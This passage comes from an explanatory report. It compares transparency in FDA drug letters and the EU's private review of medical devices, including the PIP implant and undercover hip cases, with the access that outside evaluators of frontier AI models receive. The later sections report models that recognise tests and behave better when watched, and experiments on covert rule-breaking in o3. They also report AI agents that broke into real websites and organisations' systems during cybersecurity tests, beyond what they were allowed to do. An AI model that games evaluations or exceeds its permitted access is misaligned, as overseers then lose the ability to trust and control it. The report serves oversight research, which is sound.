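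The legal objection is stronger. Dickos and Butler (2026), in *CRL Release Update*, review the petitioner's evidence on 127 published letters about unapproved drugs. For at least 36 of them (28%), nobody had previously disclosed that the application existed, and the regulation plainly forbids the FDA to reveal the existence of such applications. The share is surprisingly high, given that companies announced nearly all the new drug applications in the 2016 study that CSPI cites. This is most likely because the letters all concern applications the FDA had refused, which companies have less reason to publicise.

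According to RAPS, Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, told an industry meeting in June that the releases also broke the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. The petitioner similarly argued that the FDA had reversed a position it had held for several decades without explaining why or considering the companies that relied on it. No court has ruled on this. But an agency has to follow its own regulations, even bad ones, until it changes them, and Makary's request to Congress suggests some doubt about whether the FDA already had the power.

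The evidence of commercial harm is weaker. The petitioner said the FDA had left substantive problems visible in almost half the letters, but it identified only four as revealing detailed and highly sensitive clinical information. It did not specifically accuse the agency of publishing a trade secret.

The petitioner also asked that companies be heard before publication, a modest request given that the FDA already lets them object before it releases their records under the Freedom of Information Act. The FDA chose the redactions in its refusal letters without consulting the companies, and Capricor said it got no warning. A company may know that a harmless-looking detail would help a competitor, and the detail can't be taken back once the letter is online. Dickos and Butler doubt the petitioner's claim that consultation would save the FDA work, though they think it might produce better redactions.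 Consultation would also give companies time to sue before publication, and PTC's case in Europe kept a trial report closed for more than four years. But lawsuits are public, so suing would be awkward for a company that wants to hide its application.

### How Europe explains a refusal

The EMA routinely tells the public why it refused a drug. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*, describes a comparison of the EMA and the FDA by Gabriela Lenarczyk of the University of Copenhagen and colleagues. When the EMA refuses a drug or a company withdraws its application, the agency usually publishes an assessment report or a set of questions and answers for the public, so a company can't keep its problems quiet by withdrawing just before a refusal.

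The European documents are narratives written for outside readers, while an FDA letter is a redacted copy of what the agency sent the company. The European version is easier to understand and less likely to alarm people over a routine problem, but readers depend on the EMA to summarise the dispute fairly. Readers of an FDA letter can see exactly what the agency asked for, unless it has redacted that section. A regulator could sensibly publish both.

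Lenarczyk and colleagues suggest something close to this for the United States. The FDA would set a deadline for publishing each letter and add a short neutral summary when redactions make the letter unreadable. Companies would get brief notice and would have to justify each proposed cut by page and line, as they do in Europe, but the FDA would make the final decision. This would address the complaint about notice without giving companies a veto. Solving the legal problem would still require a new regulation or an act of Congress.

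Drug companies still apply to the EMA even though it publishes its refusals. This suggests that American companies could tolerate publication too, but it doesn't prove that publication is harmless, because companies can hardly ignore a market as large as the EU.

### A promise without a deadline

Makary could begin publishing letters without Congress or a new regulation, which is why the reform moved so fast after 15 years of delay. For the same reason, the FDA could stop in April without a vote, a hearing or an announcement. *An Incomplete Response*, a Pharmaceutical Online column by Josh Morrison of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, warned in October that the policy was unlikely to last unless the FDA settled its legal status. Liu reported the second apparent halt two weeks later.

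Any disclosure policy that depends on an official's discretion can end overnight if the official changes their mind, gets sued or leaves. A staff shortage can be enough to halt one, as the EMA's suspension of Policy 0070 showed. A regulation takes longer to write, but officials can repeal it only through a public procedure, and a court can enforce it until they do. It can also set a deadline for publication. The FDA had promised only to publish its letters "promptly", so it missed no specific deadline when they stopped appearing in April.

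## What happened when private firms reviewed medical devices?

Public agencies made the decisions about medicines described so far, but METR, Apollo Research and many other outside evaluators of AI models are private organisations. Their closest medical precedent is the European Union's system for approving devices such as pacemakers, breast implants and artificial hips.

A company that wants to sell a new artificial hip in the EU puts together a technical file on the design, the laboratory tests and whatever clinical evidence it has. It then chooses one of several dozen notified bodies, which charges a fee to review the file and audit the factory. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the company can add the CE mark and sell the hip throughout the EU. Government agencies supervise the notified bodies, but they don't normally review the hip before it goes on sale.

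The surgeon who implants the hip sees little besides the certification mark. *From embodiment to evidence*, a study of patients whose metal hips failed, points out that the manufacturer compiled the evidence, nobody had to publish it, and surgeons heard about it from the company's sales staff. The evidence could also be thin. *How Lobbying Blocked European Safety Checks For Dangerous Medical Implants*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, describes the case of Jürgen Thoma, a German who received an all-metal hip in 2005. Its maker, Zimmer, had obtained certification two years earlier without any clinical evidence, by arguing that the hip was similar enough to others already on sale. Metal debris wore off into the surrounding tissue, and surgeons had to replace the hip in 2009. In 2018 a German judge ruled that the model should not have been on the market. Zimmer denied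 that the hip was defective and appealed.

*Notified bodies* (Cohen, 2012) contrasts this system with the American one, in which the FDA itself decides whether a company may sell a device. The agency's own staff review high-risk devices. When they approve one, the FDA publishes a *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*, which describes the studies, their results, the known side effects and the reasons for approval. As with the FDA's drug reviews, outsiders can see the basis for the decision but can't rerun the analysis.

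The FDA uses private reviewers for some lower-risk devices, for which a manufacturer mostly has to show that its product is equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer picks a reviewer that the FDA has accredited and pays it directly. The reviewer makes a recommendation, and the FDA makes the final decision. For years the agency's staff routinely repeated much of the analysis, which must have cancelled out some of the time saved. The FDA also charges companies for its own reviews, but a company that dislikes the decision can't apply to another U.S. regulator instead.

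### The silicone nobody tested

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants and hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing firm, as its notified body. In 2010 French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved kind. The implants were prone to rupture, and more than 18,600 women in France alone had them removed, according to ICIJ.

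TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). It announced every visit in advance, which gave PIP time to prepare, and it never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests on the implants. Its main task was to check the design and the *quality system*, the procedures by which a factory ensures that each product matches the approved design. A manufacturer can have excellent procedures on paper and still fill its products with a material other than the approved one.

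Some warning signs appeared in the incident reports that manufacturers must file with the national regulator when they learn that a device may have caused serious harm. When an implant was torn, PIP regularly presumed that the surgeon had damaged it during removal. Some regulators had worried for years about the company's "tendency to draw inappropriate conclusions", but they kept incident reports confidential, so surgeons could not compare PIP's explanations with what they had seen.

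Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008, had them removed after the discovery. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, she argued that unannounced visits, product tests and a proper review of the business records could have exposed the fraud.

The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, what a notified body had to do. In February 2017 it ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements, the notified body had to take all the steps needed to fulfil its obligations. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, add that the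 court saw protecting patients as the purpose of a notified body's work, but left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages.

This rule is awkward because a notified body that never tests an implant or reads an invoice is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to do so. National courts also disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. Schmitt lost in Germany. In France, a commercial court in Toulon held the firm liable in 2013, even though PIP had systematically deceived it. An appeal court overturned that ruling in 2015, but another found the firm negligent in 2021.

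### A hip designed to fail

The PIP case involved fraud, and a determined fraudster might have deceived a public inspector too. In a 2012 test, the flaw was in the design that the notified bodies were asked to judge, so there was no hidden fraud at a factory to uncover.

Undercover reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, posed as representatives of a company that wanted to sell an all-metal hip. Their dossier described a fictitious implant modelled on one that its manufacturer had recalled in 2010 for safety reasons. According to *Undercover action* (Godlee, 2012), they approached 14 of the 78 notified bodies and eventually submitted the dossier to one, which was happy with the design and confirmed that it would approve the hip, subject to manufacturing documents and a factory visit.

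ICIJ identifies this firm as EVPU, from Slovakia, whose staff told the reporters on hidden camera that its price was good and its work "very fast". Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* mentions a second provisional approval, in the Czech Republic. A representative of one notified body said it was on the manufacturer's side, not the patients', and the fee depended on whether the application passed. In Seoul, the reporters heard a sales pitch from the Korean partner of a Czech notified body. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) quotes an employee as telling them, "We only focus on how to help our clients."

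Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports the notified bodies' replies. EVPU declined to comment, and the Czech firm, ITC, said it had complied with the law. SGS, whose Budapest office had advised the reporters on how to market a Chinese-made hip as European, said its technical review would have caught the problems and led it to refuse the certificate.

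SGS may well have been right about its own review. The reporters never obtained a final certificate, and a sales meeting is poor evidence of how a firm's engineers would have behaved. Nor does the investigation show that most notified bodies were lenient. But a manufacturer needed only one that was. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the 78 had an independent 2% chance of passing a dangerous design. A manufacturer willing to try them all would have a chance of

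$$1 - 0.98^{78} \approx 0.79$$

of getting it approved, compared with 2% at a single agency with the same standards. In practice nobody would apply to 78 firms, but nobody would have to if some had a reputation for being easy.

Secrecy made this worse. The CE mark on a high-risk device includes the notified body's number, so a surgeon could find out who had certified a hip implant. But without access to the reviews, the surgeon couldn't tell a careful notified body from a careless one. Notified bodies therefore gained little from being careful, while manufacturers could easily compare their prices and speed.

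### Did European patients do worse?

In 2008, before either scandal, the European Commission proposed options that included moving the assessment of high-risk devices to the EMA. Manufacturers and notified bodies objected, while doctors, academics and patients were largely in favour. By 2012 the Commission had dropped the idea. It cited American studies that found Europe approved devices faster than the United States and just as safely. According to ICIJ, the Commission did not mention that industry lobby groups had paid for the studies.

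Industry campaigners used the same argument to help defeat a stronger version of the reform in the European Parliament in 2013. In their video, an actor played "Florence", a patient with dangerously high blood pressure who could not wait three extra years for a new treatment, a catheter that disables nerves near the kidney. The catheter had been available in Europe since 2010. Three months after the vote, an American trial in 535 patients found that the treatment lowered blood pressure no more than a sham procedure. The catheter's maker, Medtronic, blamed the trial's design. The FDA approved an improved version in 2023, but European patients had been treated with the original for years before anyone tested it properly.

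Better evidence came from a 2016 *BMJ* study of 206 devices approved in both the EU and the US. Those approved first in the EU had nearly three times the rate of safety alerts and recalls of those approved first in the US. This fits the view that notified bodies were too lenient, but it doesn't show how much the fees contributed. EU law also required less evidence than American law for innovative devices, so even a perfectly independent reviewer would have had to approve some devices that the FDA would have rejected. Companies may also have taken their riskier designs to Europe first.

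When a manufacturer could choose its reviewer, pay it and keep its findings secret, outsiders had no good way to notice poor work. They learned about TÜV Rheinland's inspections because PIP collapsed, and about EVPU's standards because reporters lied to it. The record doesn't show that private review fails in general, because nobody knows how many ordinary reviews were good or bad.

### What the 2017 regulation changed

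In 2017, the EU replaced the old rules with the Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, which took effect in 2021. Several of its provisions respond to weaknesses that the two cases had exposed.

| Weakness | New rule |
|---|---|
| A single country could license a lax notified body | The national authority assesses applicants jointly with experts from the Commission and other member states |
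| Manufacturers knew when inspectors were coming | The notified body makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years and tests a sample of devices |
| A manufacturer could withdraw an application and quietly try elsewhere | It must declare earlier withdrawals and refusals to the next notified body |
| Nobody checked the clinical review of the riskiest implants | An EU expert panel can give an opinion, and a notified body that doesn't follow it must explain why |
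| Doctors and patients couldn't see the evidence | The manufacturer writes a public summary of safety and clinical performance for implants and other high-risk devices |
| No central register of devices existed | Manufacturers, notified bodies and authorities enter information in a shared database, Eudamed |

An unannounced visit with product tests might have caught PIP, though one visit every five years is infrequent. The joint assessments matter because a certificate from any EU country is valid throughout the EU, so patients in Germany depend on how strictly Slovakia supervises its notified bodies.

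The public summary is weaker than the American one. The manufacturer writes it and the notified body checks it, but the notified body's own assessment remains confidential. Alan Fraser, a cardiologist in Wales, had asked for access to these assessments, as doctors have for new drugs. Manufacturers also still choose and pay the notified bodies that review their devices. Glenis Willmott, who led the Parliament's work on the final text, told ICIJ that ending this financial relationship was "not politically achievable".

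Article 109 of the EU Medical Device Regulation requires everyone involved in applying the regulation to keep confidential any personal data, trade secrets and commercially confidential information, and anything whose release would undermine inspections, investigations or audits. The protection for commercial information doesn't apply if "disclosure is in the public interest" (Advisera, *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*). This exception allows more disclosure than American drug law does, but the article doesn't specify who should weigh the public interest or how. A notified body that published a client's secrets on that basis would take a considerable legal risk.

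National regulators were cautious about releasing incident reports both before and after lawmakers agreed the regulation. ICIJ's partners requested detailed reports in 16 European countries, and in every country they got refusals or incomplete, heavily redacted answers. Belgian officials estimated that one person would need 5,489 days to black out the patient data and commercial information. British regulators refused to release even the reports on a single sterilisation implant, Essure, saying that would breach the manufacturer's commercial secrecy.

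Ronald Boumans, who was helping the Commission develop Eudamed, was disappointed by this secrecy but said the authorities feared that companies would report fewer accidents if the public could read the reports. Their worry was reasonable, since accidents were under-reported even in the confidential system. But the FDA publishes such reports and still receives more than two million a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. Publication doesn't stop companies from reporting when the law requires it, though some may word their reports more carefully.

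### Fewer reviewers and a long queue

Stricter rules left fewer notified bodies. *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe* reports that closer scrutiny after the hip investigation had already cut the number under the old rules from 75 to 58. By February 2020, only 11 had qualified under the new rules. The reform was partly intended to reduce the number, since patients are no worse off when a lax notified body loses its licence.

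But manufacturers needed new certificates for both new devices and those already on sale. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the regulation and issued 1,990 certificates. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) acknowledges that some devices ran short and that manufacturers withdrew others that hospitals regarded as critical. The EU responded by repeatedly extending the deadlines, so many older devices can stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028 with certificates from the old system. Gemmell's *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification* (2026) still blamed the backlog on a shortage of notified bodies.

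The EU tightened the rules for notified bodies, the private firms that review devices, just as it gave them far more work. It might have avoided part of the queue by licensing enough of them first and recertifying old devices in stages, starting with the riskiest.

Eudamed fell behind too. The EU had planned to have it ready in 2020, but Morgan Lewis' *Date set for mandatory application of European database on medical devices* (2025) describes repeated delays that also held up other parts of the regulation. Four of its six modules became compulsory on 28 May 2026. The Austrian regulator BASG's *Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED* (2025) lists them as the registers of companies, devices and certificates, plus a market surveillance module that only authorities can use. Osborne Clarke's *EU triggers mandatory Eudamed use for diagnostics and medtech from May 2026* (2025) says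 the modules for incident reports and clinical studies were still to follow. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reported that in August 2026 a trade group was still asking the authorities to give notified bodies access to the database.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the EU's medical device regulation that would keep private review but reduce its burden. Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that devices would no longer need recertification every five years. Notified bodies would get more flexibility over how often they audit manufacturers, and small manufacturers would pay lower fees. Joint teams of national and EU experts would also help monitor notified bodies after they are licensed. The Council of the European Union reports broad support among governments, but several worry about the cost of these teams and whether smaller notified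 bodies could survive on lower fees.

The European Parliament's health committee voted on the proposal on 3 December 2026. It kept most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, and the full Parliament hopes to vote early in 2027. On the day of the committee vote, the TÜV-Verband, the trade association for TÜV Rheinland and other German testing firms, warned that fewer independent checks could put patients at risk. Its members earn money from those checks, but the PIP case makes the warning hard to dismiss.

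### The FDA's hidden reports

The FDA reviewed high-risk devices itself and published its reasons, but for two decades it kept a large share of its incident reports out of public view. American companies normally report each malfunction or injury individually, and the reports appear in a public database called MAUDE. Under the *alternative summary reporting* programme, which began in 1997, the FDA let some companies send it quarterly summaries instead. MedTech Dive reported 108 exemptions from individual reporting.

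The FDA accepted summaries so that its staff could concentrate on new problems instead of reading thousands of near-identical reports about well-understood ones. This was a sensible way to organise the agency's work, but doctors and patients couldn't see the summaries, and a well-understood problem can still be common. In 2016, the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the FDA received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports through the hidden summaries.

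Kaiser Health News, an American news service, revealed in March 2019 that companies had filed 1.1 million reports through the programme since 2016. In May the FDA announced that it would end the programme (Brennan, 2019, *FDA to End Alternative Summary Reporting for Devices*). In June it published the whole archive of more than six million reports, including over 350,000 on breast implants (ICIJ, *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*). Another 2.1 million concerned dental implants (Medical Xpress, 2019).

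Companies were not supposed to use the programme to report deaths, but KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* found 59 death reports in the archive. Companies appeared to have corrected only eight of them in later summaries. The FDA replied that the 59 made up 0.001% of all the reports, and that it had revoked some companies' exemptions for repeatedly filing ineligible events. Some of the death reports were errors or described deaths with causes other than the device, but nobody outside the FDA and the companies could check which ones until the archive opened.

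Public ownership didn't prevent this kind of secrecy at the FDA, but it made the secrecy easier to end, because one agency held all the reports and could publish 20 years of them at once. The FDA did so seven months after ICIJ showed that breast implant makers had used summary reporting to conceal thousands of apparent injuries. The archive is still separate from MAUDE, so anyone who wants a full count of an older device's problems has to search both.

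## How much do outside evaluators of frontier models get to see?

Most outside evaluators of AI models see only what the developer agrees to show them, because they have no power to withhold certification. A notified body, by contrast, can refuse to certify an artificial hip if the manufacturer withholds part of the technical file. Access for AI evaluators has ranged from less than a week of testing to working in the developer's office.

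### What each kind of access can reveal

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With *black-box* access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, and sometimes the chain of thought. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view inside the model. It might include *log-probabilities*, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word, or some of its *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. With *white-box* access, an evaluator can inspect all the activations, use *gradients* (measures of how small changes would alter the output) and *fine-tune* the model (train it further).

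A developer can give an evaluator extensive access to a model but share almost nothing about how it was made, whether through documents or conversations with staff.

| Access | What an evaluator can find | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Faults in the product on sale | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Black-box | Dangerous abilities that show up in the answers, and ways round the safeguards | Rare behaviour, and anything the model holds back |
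| Grey-box | How likely an answer was, even if it never appeared | Abilities that a little more training would bring out |
| White-box | Abilities that safety training suppressed without removing, and signs that the model recognises a test | How the developer trained the model and what its own tests found |
| Documents and staff | Whether the developer's claims match its records, and which tests nobody ran | Anything the staff leave out |

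Black-box access can be better than it sounds. If the developer turns off its filters and supplies a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, the evaluator can estimate the most harm the model could do. But sampling answers is a poor way to find rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator with time for 200 tries has a chance of only

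$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 0.18$$

of seeing it even once, and would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance. If the answer is short, log-probabilities reveal the one-in-1,000 figure straight away. They help less with an agent that works for hours, because it can reach the same bad outcome in countless ways.

Some developers publish their models' weights, which gives anyone white-box access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 2025 assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen that involved no help from the companies. METR could run those models however it liked, but the developers didn't have to show it their internal test results.

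### What the European code asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out what developers should give outside evaluators. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for each serious risk, as well as running their own tests.

A developer may go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment. The second is when it looked for evaluators early enough, for example through a public call, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter a lot, because Europe ran short of notified bodies when it tightened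 the rules for devices, and far fewer organisations can test a frontier model.

The Code is vague about what the evaluators should see. They should get "appropriate" access, information and time, and access can count as appropriate if it follows "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative processes". Charnock and colleagues propose a concrete meaning for each of these terms.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Their reading of the Code | When it might suit |
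|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "The state of the art" | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

This interpretation is the researchers' own and doesn't bind the European Commission. If they are right, a developer could keep its promise while letting evaluators of some models only send prompts and read answers. Labels for access also vary. Charnock and colleagues count a limited view of activations as grey-box access, while Apollo Research calls any access to activations white-box. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's offer of "grey-box access" unless it lists the tools.

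### What evaluators have been given so far

Since GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI has let outsiders test early *checkpoints*, snapshots of a model saved during training. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that evaluators of its o3 model in 2025 received both early checkpoints and the final release candidates. Early checkpoints give evaluators more time, but their results may not hold for the finished model.

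Time has often been the tightest limit. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, about half the 20 business days that mark the start of Charnock and colleagues' longest category. With less than a week, evaluators mostly have to run tests they already have. They have little time to design new ones or to find out whether a strange result comes from the model or from a bug in their own software.

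Evaluators have gained access to more than the models' answers. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR's and Apollo's access to its models' reasoning began with GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risk that AI agents might act against the companies using them. It covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and drew on internal models, raw reasoning text and non-public company information. For a separate review that March, METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work.

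Evaluators then began to work inside the companies. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the incident, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In September Anthropic promised to host *embedded evaluators*, who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised "employee-like access" too.

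| Start | Evaluator and developer | Length | What the evaluator gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | METR at Anthropic | Not announced | "Employee-like" access for six people, using company equipment |
| November 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff |
| December 2026 | Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected internal tests and documents |

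Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what a company and its evaluators know about the company's systems. But *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic's earlier announcement of a similar arrangement with the consulting firm, acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see. The phrase "employee-like" doesn't specify what they should see, because employees of a large company don't all see the same things.

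OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI declined.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics also object to limits on evaluators' access to employees and internal messages. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because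 employees "tell you what you’re missing". OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Von Arx has a good point about staff. Documents contain only what someone chose to write down, and an outsider may not know which ones to ask for. Peter Doshi's team, for example, took years to learn how many Tamiflu trials Roche had run. A list of approved employees also makes it easy for the company to learn who has talked, which may discourage those with the most to say.

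METR and Goodfire are also taking part in OpenAI's programme. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. METR can sample checkpoints from the run, read records of what the model did, and choose its own priorities within those limits. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse what happens inside the models. Its work is the clearest example of white-box evaluation among the four evaluators, but its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers.

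### When a model suspects a test

Some models recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), argues that black-box tests are no longer enough for this reason. A model that could recognise a test and deceive its developer might look harmless until it is released.

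Apollo gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a test in which a high score might have led the developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, so there was little sign that it was underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in a version of the test without that threat. Because of this evidence, which the answers alone would not have revealed, OpenAI advised readers to be cautious about the good result.

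An earlier experiment with o3 showed that such suspicions can change what a model does. Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning partway through a task and counted how often it then took a *covert action*, such as secretly breaking a rule.

| Change to the reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| Removed thoughts about being tested | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Inserted thoughts about being tested | 24.5% | 18.6% |

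The starting rates differ, so the two rows aren't directly comparable, but both changes point the same way. Removing the suspicion nearly doubled the rate of bad behaviour. An evaluator who can only send prompts can't run this experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always reveal that it suspects a test either. When Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs that the model suspected a test without saying so in 6.5% of cases, while the model stated this suspicion in only 0.8%. A later method, which translates activations into ordinary language, detected unstated suspicion 16% of the time. These methods could misinterpret activations, so the exact rates are uncertain, but an evaluator who saw only the reasoning would probably have missed most of the cases.

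Apollo wants evaluators to get the model's raw reasoning and activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune the model. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested when running its own tests, Apollo thinks outside evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, it thinks they should get whatever the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

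Apollo specialises in testing models for deception, so it would benefit from deeper access. But most of its evidence comes from developers' own experiments, so its last request is hard to dispute. If Anthropic's researchers needed activations to interpret their own tests, an outsider checking those tests will usually need them too. The case is weaker for other risks. A model that writes working instructions for a biological weapon has shown that it can, whether or not it suspected a test. A refusal or a wrong answer, however, would leave open whether it can.

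### Why developers hold back

Evaluators handle some of the industry's most valuable secrets, and many are small organisations. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Its taskforce consulted 39 experts, including developers and evaluators, and identified seven security risks.

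| Risk | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the model |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone rebuilds its abilities from what the access reveals |
| Model manipulation | Someone tampers with the model |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone learns how to get round the safeguards |
| Accidental exposure | The evaluator leaks something by mistake |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals a password or API key |
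| Access persistence | The evaluator's access outlasts the evaluation |

Any of these could lead to what the taskforce calls *weaponisation*, the use of a model to cause harm. An *access-risk matrix* then rates how serious each risk is under each of six types of access, from simple queries to model internals, training data and the computers themselves.

The matrix is useful mainly because it breaks the general claim that access is dangerous into specific risks. A developer can see which risks a particular request raises and choose safeguards for those. Hurel and colleagues also say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible for each safeguard. The ratings come from expert judgement, though, with few public incidents to check them against. Google supported the project.

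Charnock and colleagues add more specific worries. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and details of its design. Evaluators who work for several developers might carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. The developer's staff also have to set up access and answer questions, which could delay a release. They think developers can manage most of this with ordinary precautions, such as temporary accounts, reading rooms and a single contact person.

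METR has had two near misses this year. METR (2026) reports that in one of them, in March, an attacker found a server that a METR researcher had set up to run AI agents. A flaw in the server's software, which an AI had largely written, had switched off the login page. The attacker asked an agent for its API key, then used about $600,000 worth of a developer's models over three weeks. METR didn't notice at first, partly because its own tests use so much computing and the developer had provided the credits for free.

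The key worked only for models that were already public. The second incident came closer to exposing confidential information. In May, hackers apparently looking for money, and perhaps for access to frontier models, began probing METR's systems. Around the same time, METR accidentally left open a route to its unpublished test data, which by another mistake included some output from private models. An independent security researcher found and reported the open route. The hackers had tried it too, but METR found no sign that they got in.

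METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public website from its internal systems. It puts information about a developer's architecture, training methods, release dates and internal incidents in its most sensitive category of data, and access to models without their safeguards one step lower. This ranking seems to reflect the harm a leak would do to the developer more than the harm it would do to everyone else.

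### When the model gets out

In the incidents that followed in the summer, models broke into other people's computers during tests that outside evaluators were running. These incidents don't fit well into RUSI's seven categories, because no person stole or leaked anything.

One of these evaluators, the cybersecurity testing firm Irregular, told models from several developers to attack a fictional target. It told them they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. The target shared its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into that website, according to OpenAI (2026). Anthropic found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

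The UK AI Security Institute gave the models it was testing internet access so that they would work more like real attackers, but it didn't tell them how they could and couldn't use it. The test began on 25 July. On 28 July, the institute saw unusual data transfers and noticed that models had gone beyond the test. It later counted 19 such events, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and then asked evaluators to accept new rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes four main ones for tests of models with reduced cyber safeguards:

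- **Isolation.** Tests run in a sealed environment without internet access, unless Anthropic and the evaluator agree that they can reliably catch and stop a model that goes too far.
- **Checks beforehand.** The evaluator asks the model to try to escape, under close supervision, and confirms that each task has a solution. A model that faces an impossible task is more likely to look for a way round it.
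- **Clear limits.** The prompt tells the model what it may and may not do. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", because the second may turn out to be false.
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor follows the model's reasoning and actions, and ends the test if it goes out of bounds.

OpenAI set no comparable rules in its August announcement, but promised to review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company published seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication.

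Anthropic's rules are sensible, and they don't require developers to show evaluators any less. The danger came from giving a powerful model a route to the internet, which can also happen in a developer's own tests. Anthropic found misconfigured test environments of its own, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. That danger is not a reason to stop evaluators from reading safety reports or interviewing engineers.

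### Testing without showing

A developer can offer some grey-box and white-box tools through an API without handing over the weights, for example by returning the activations for a given prompt. This solves only the developer's half of the mutual privacy problem, because the developer can still see the evaluator's questions.

In 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners ran a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that was meant to protect both the developer and the evaluator. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the test, which worked roughly as follows.

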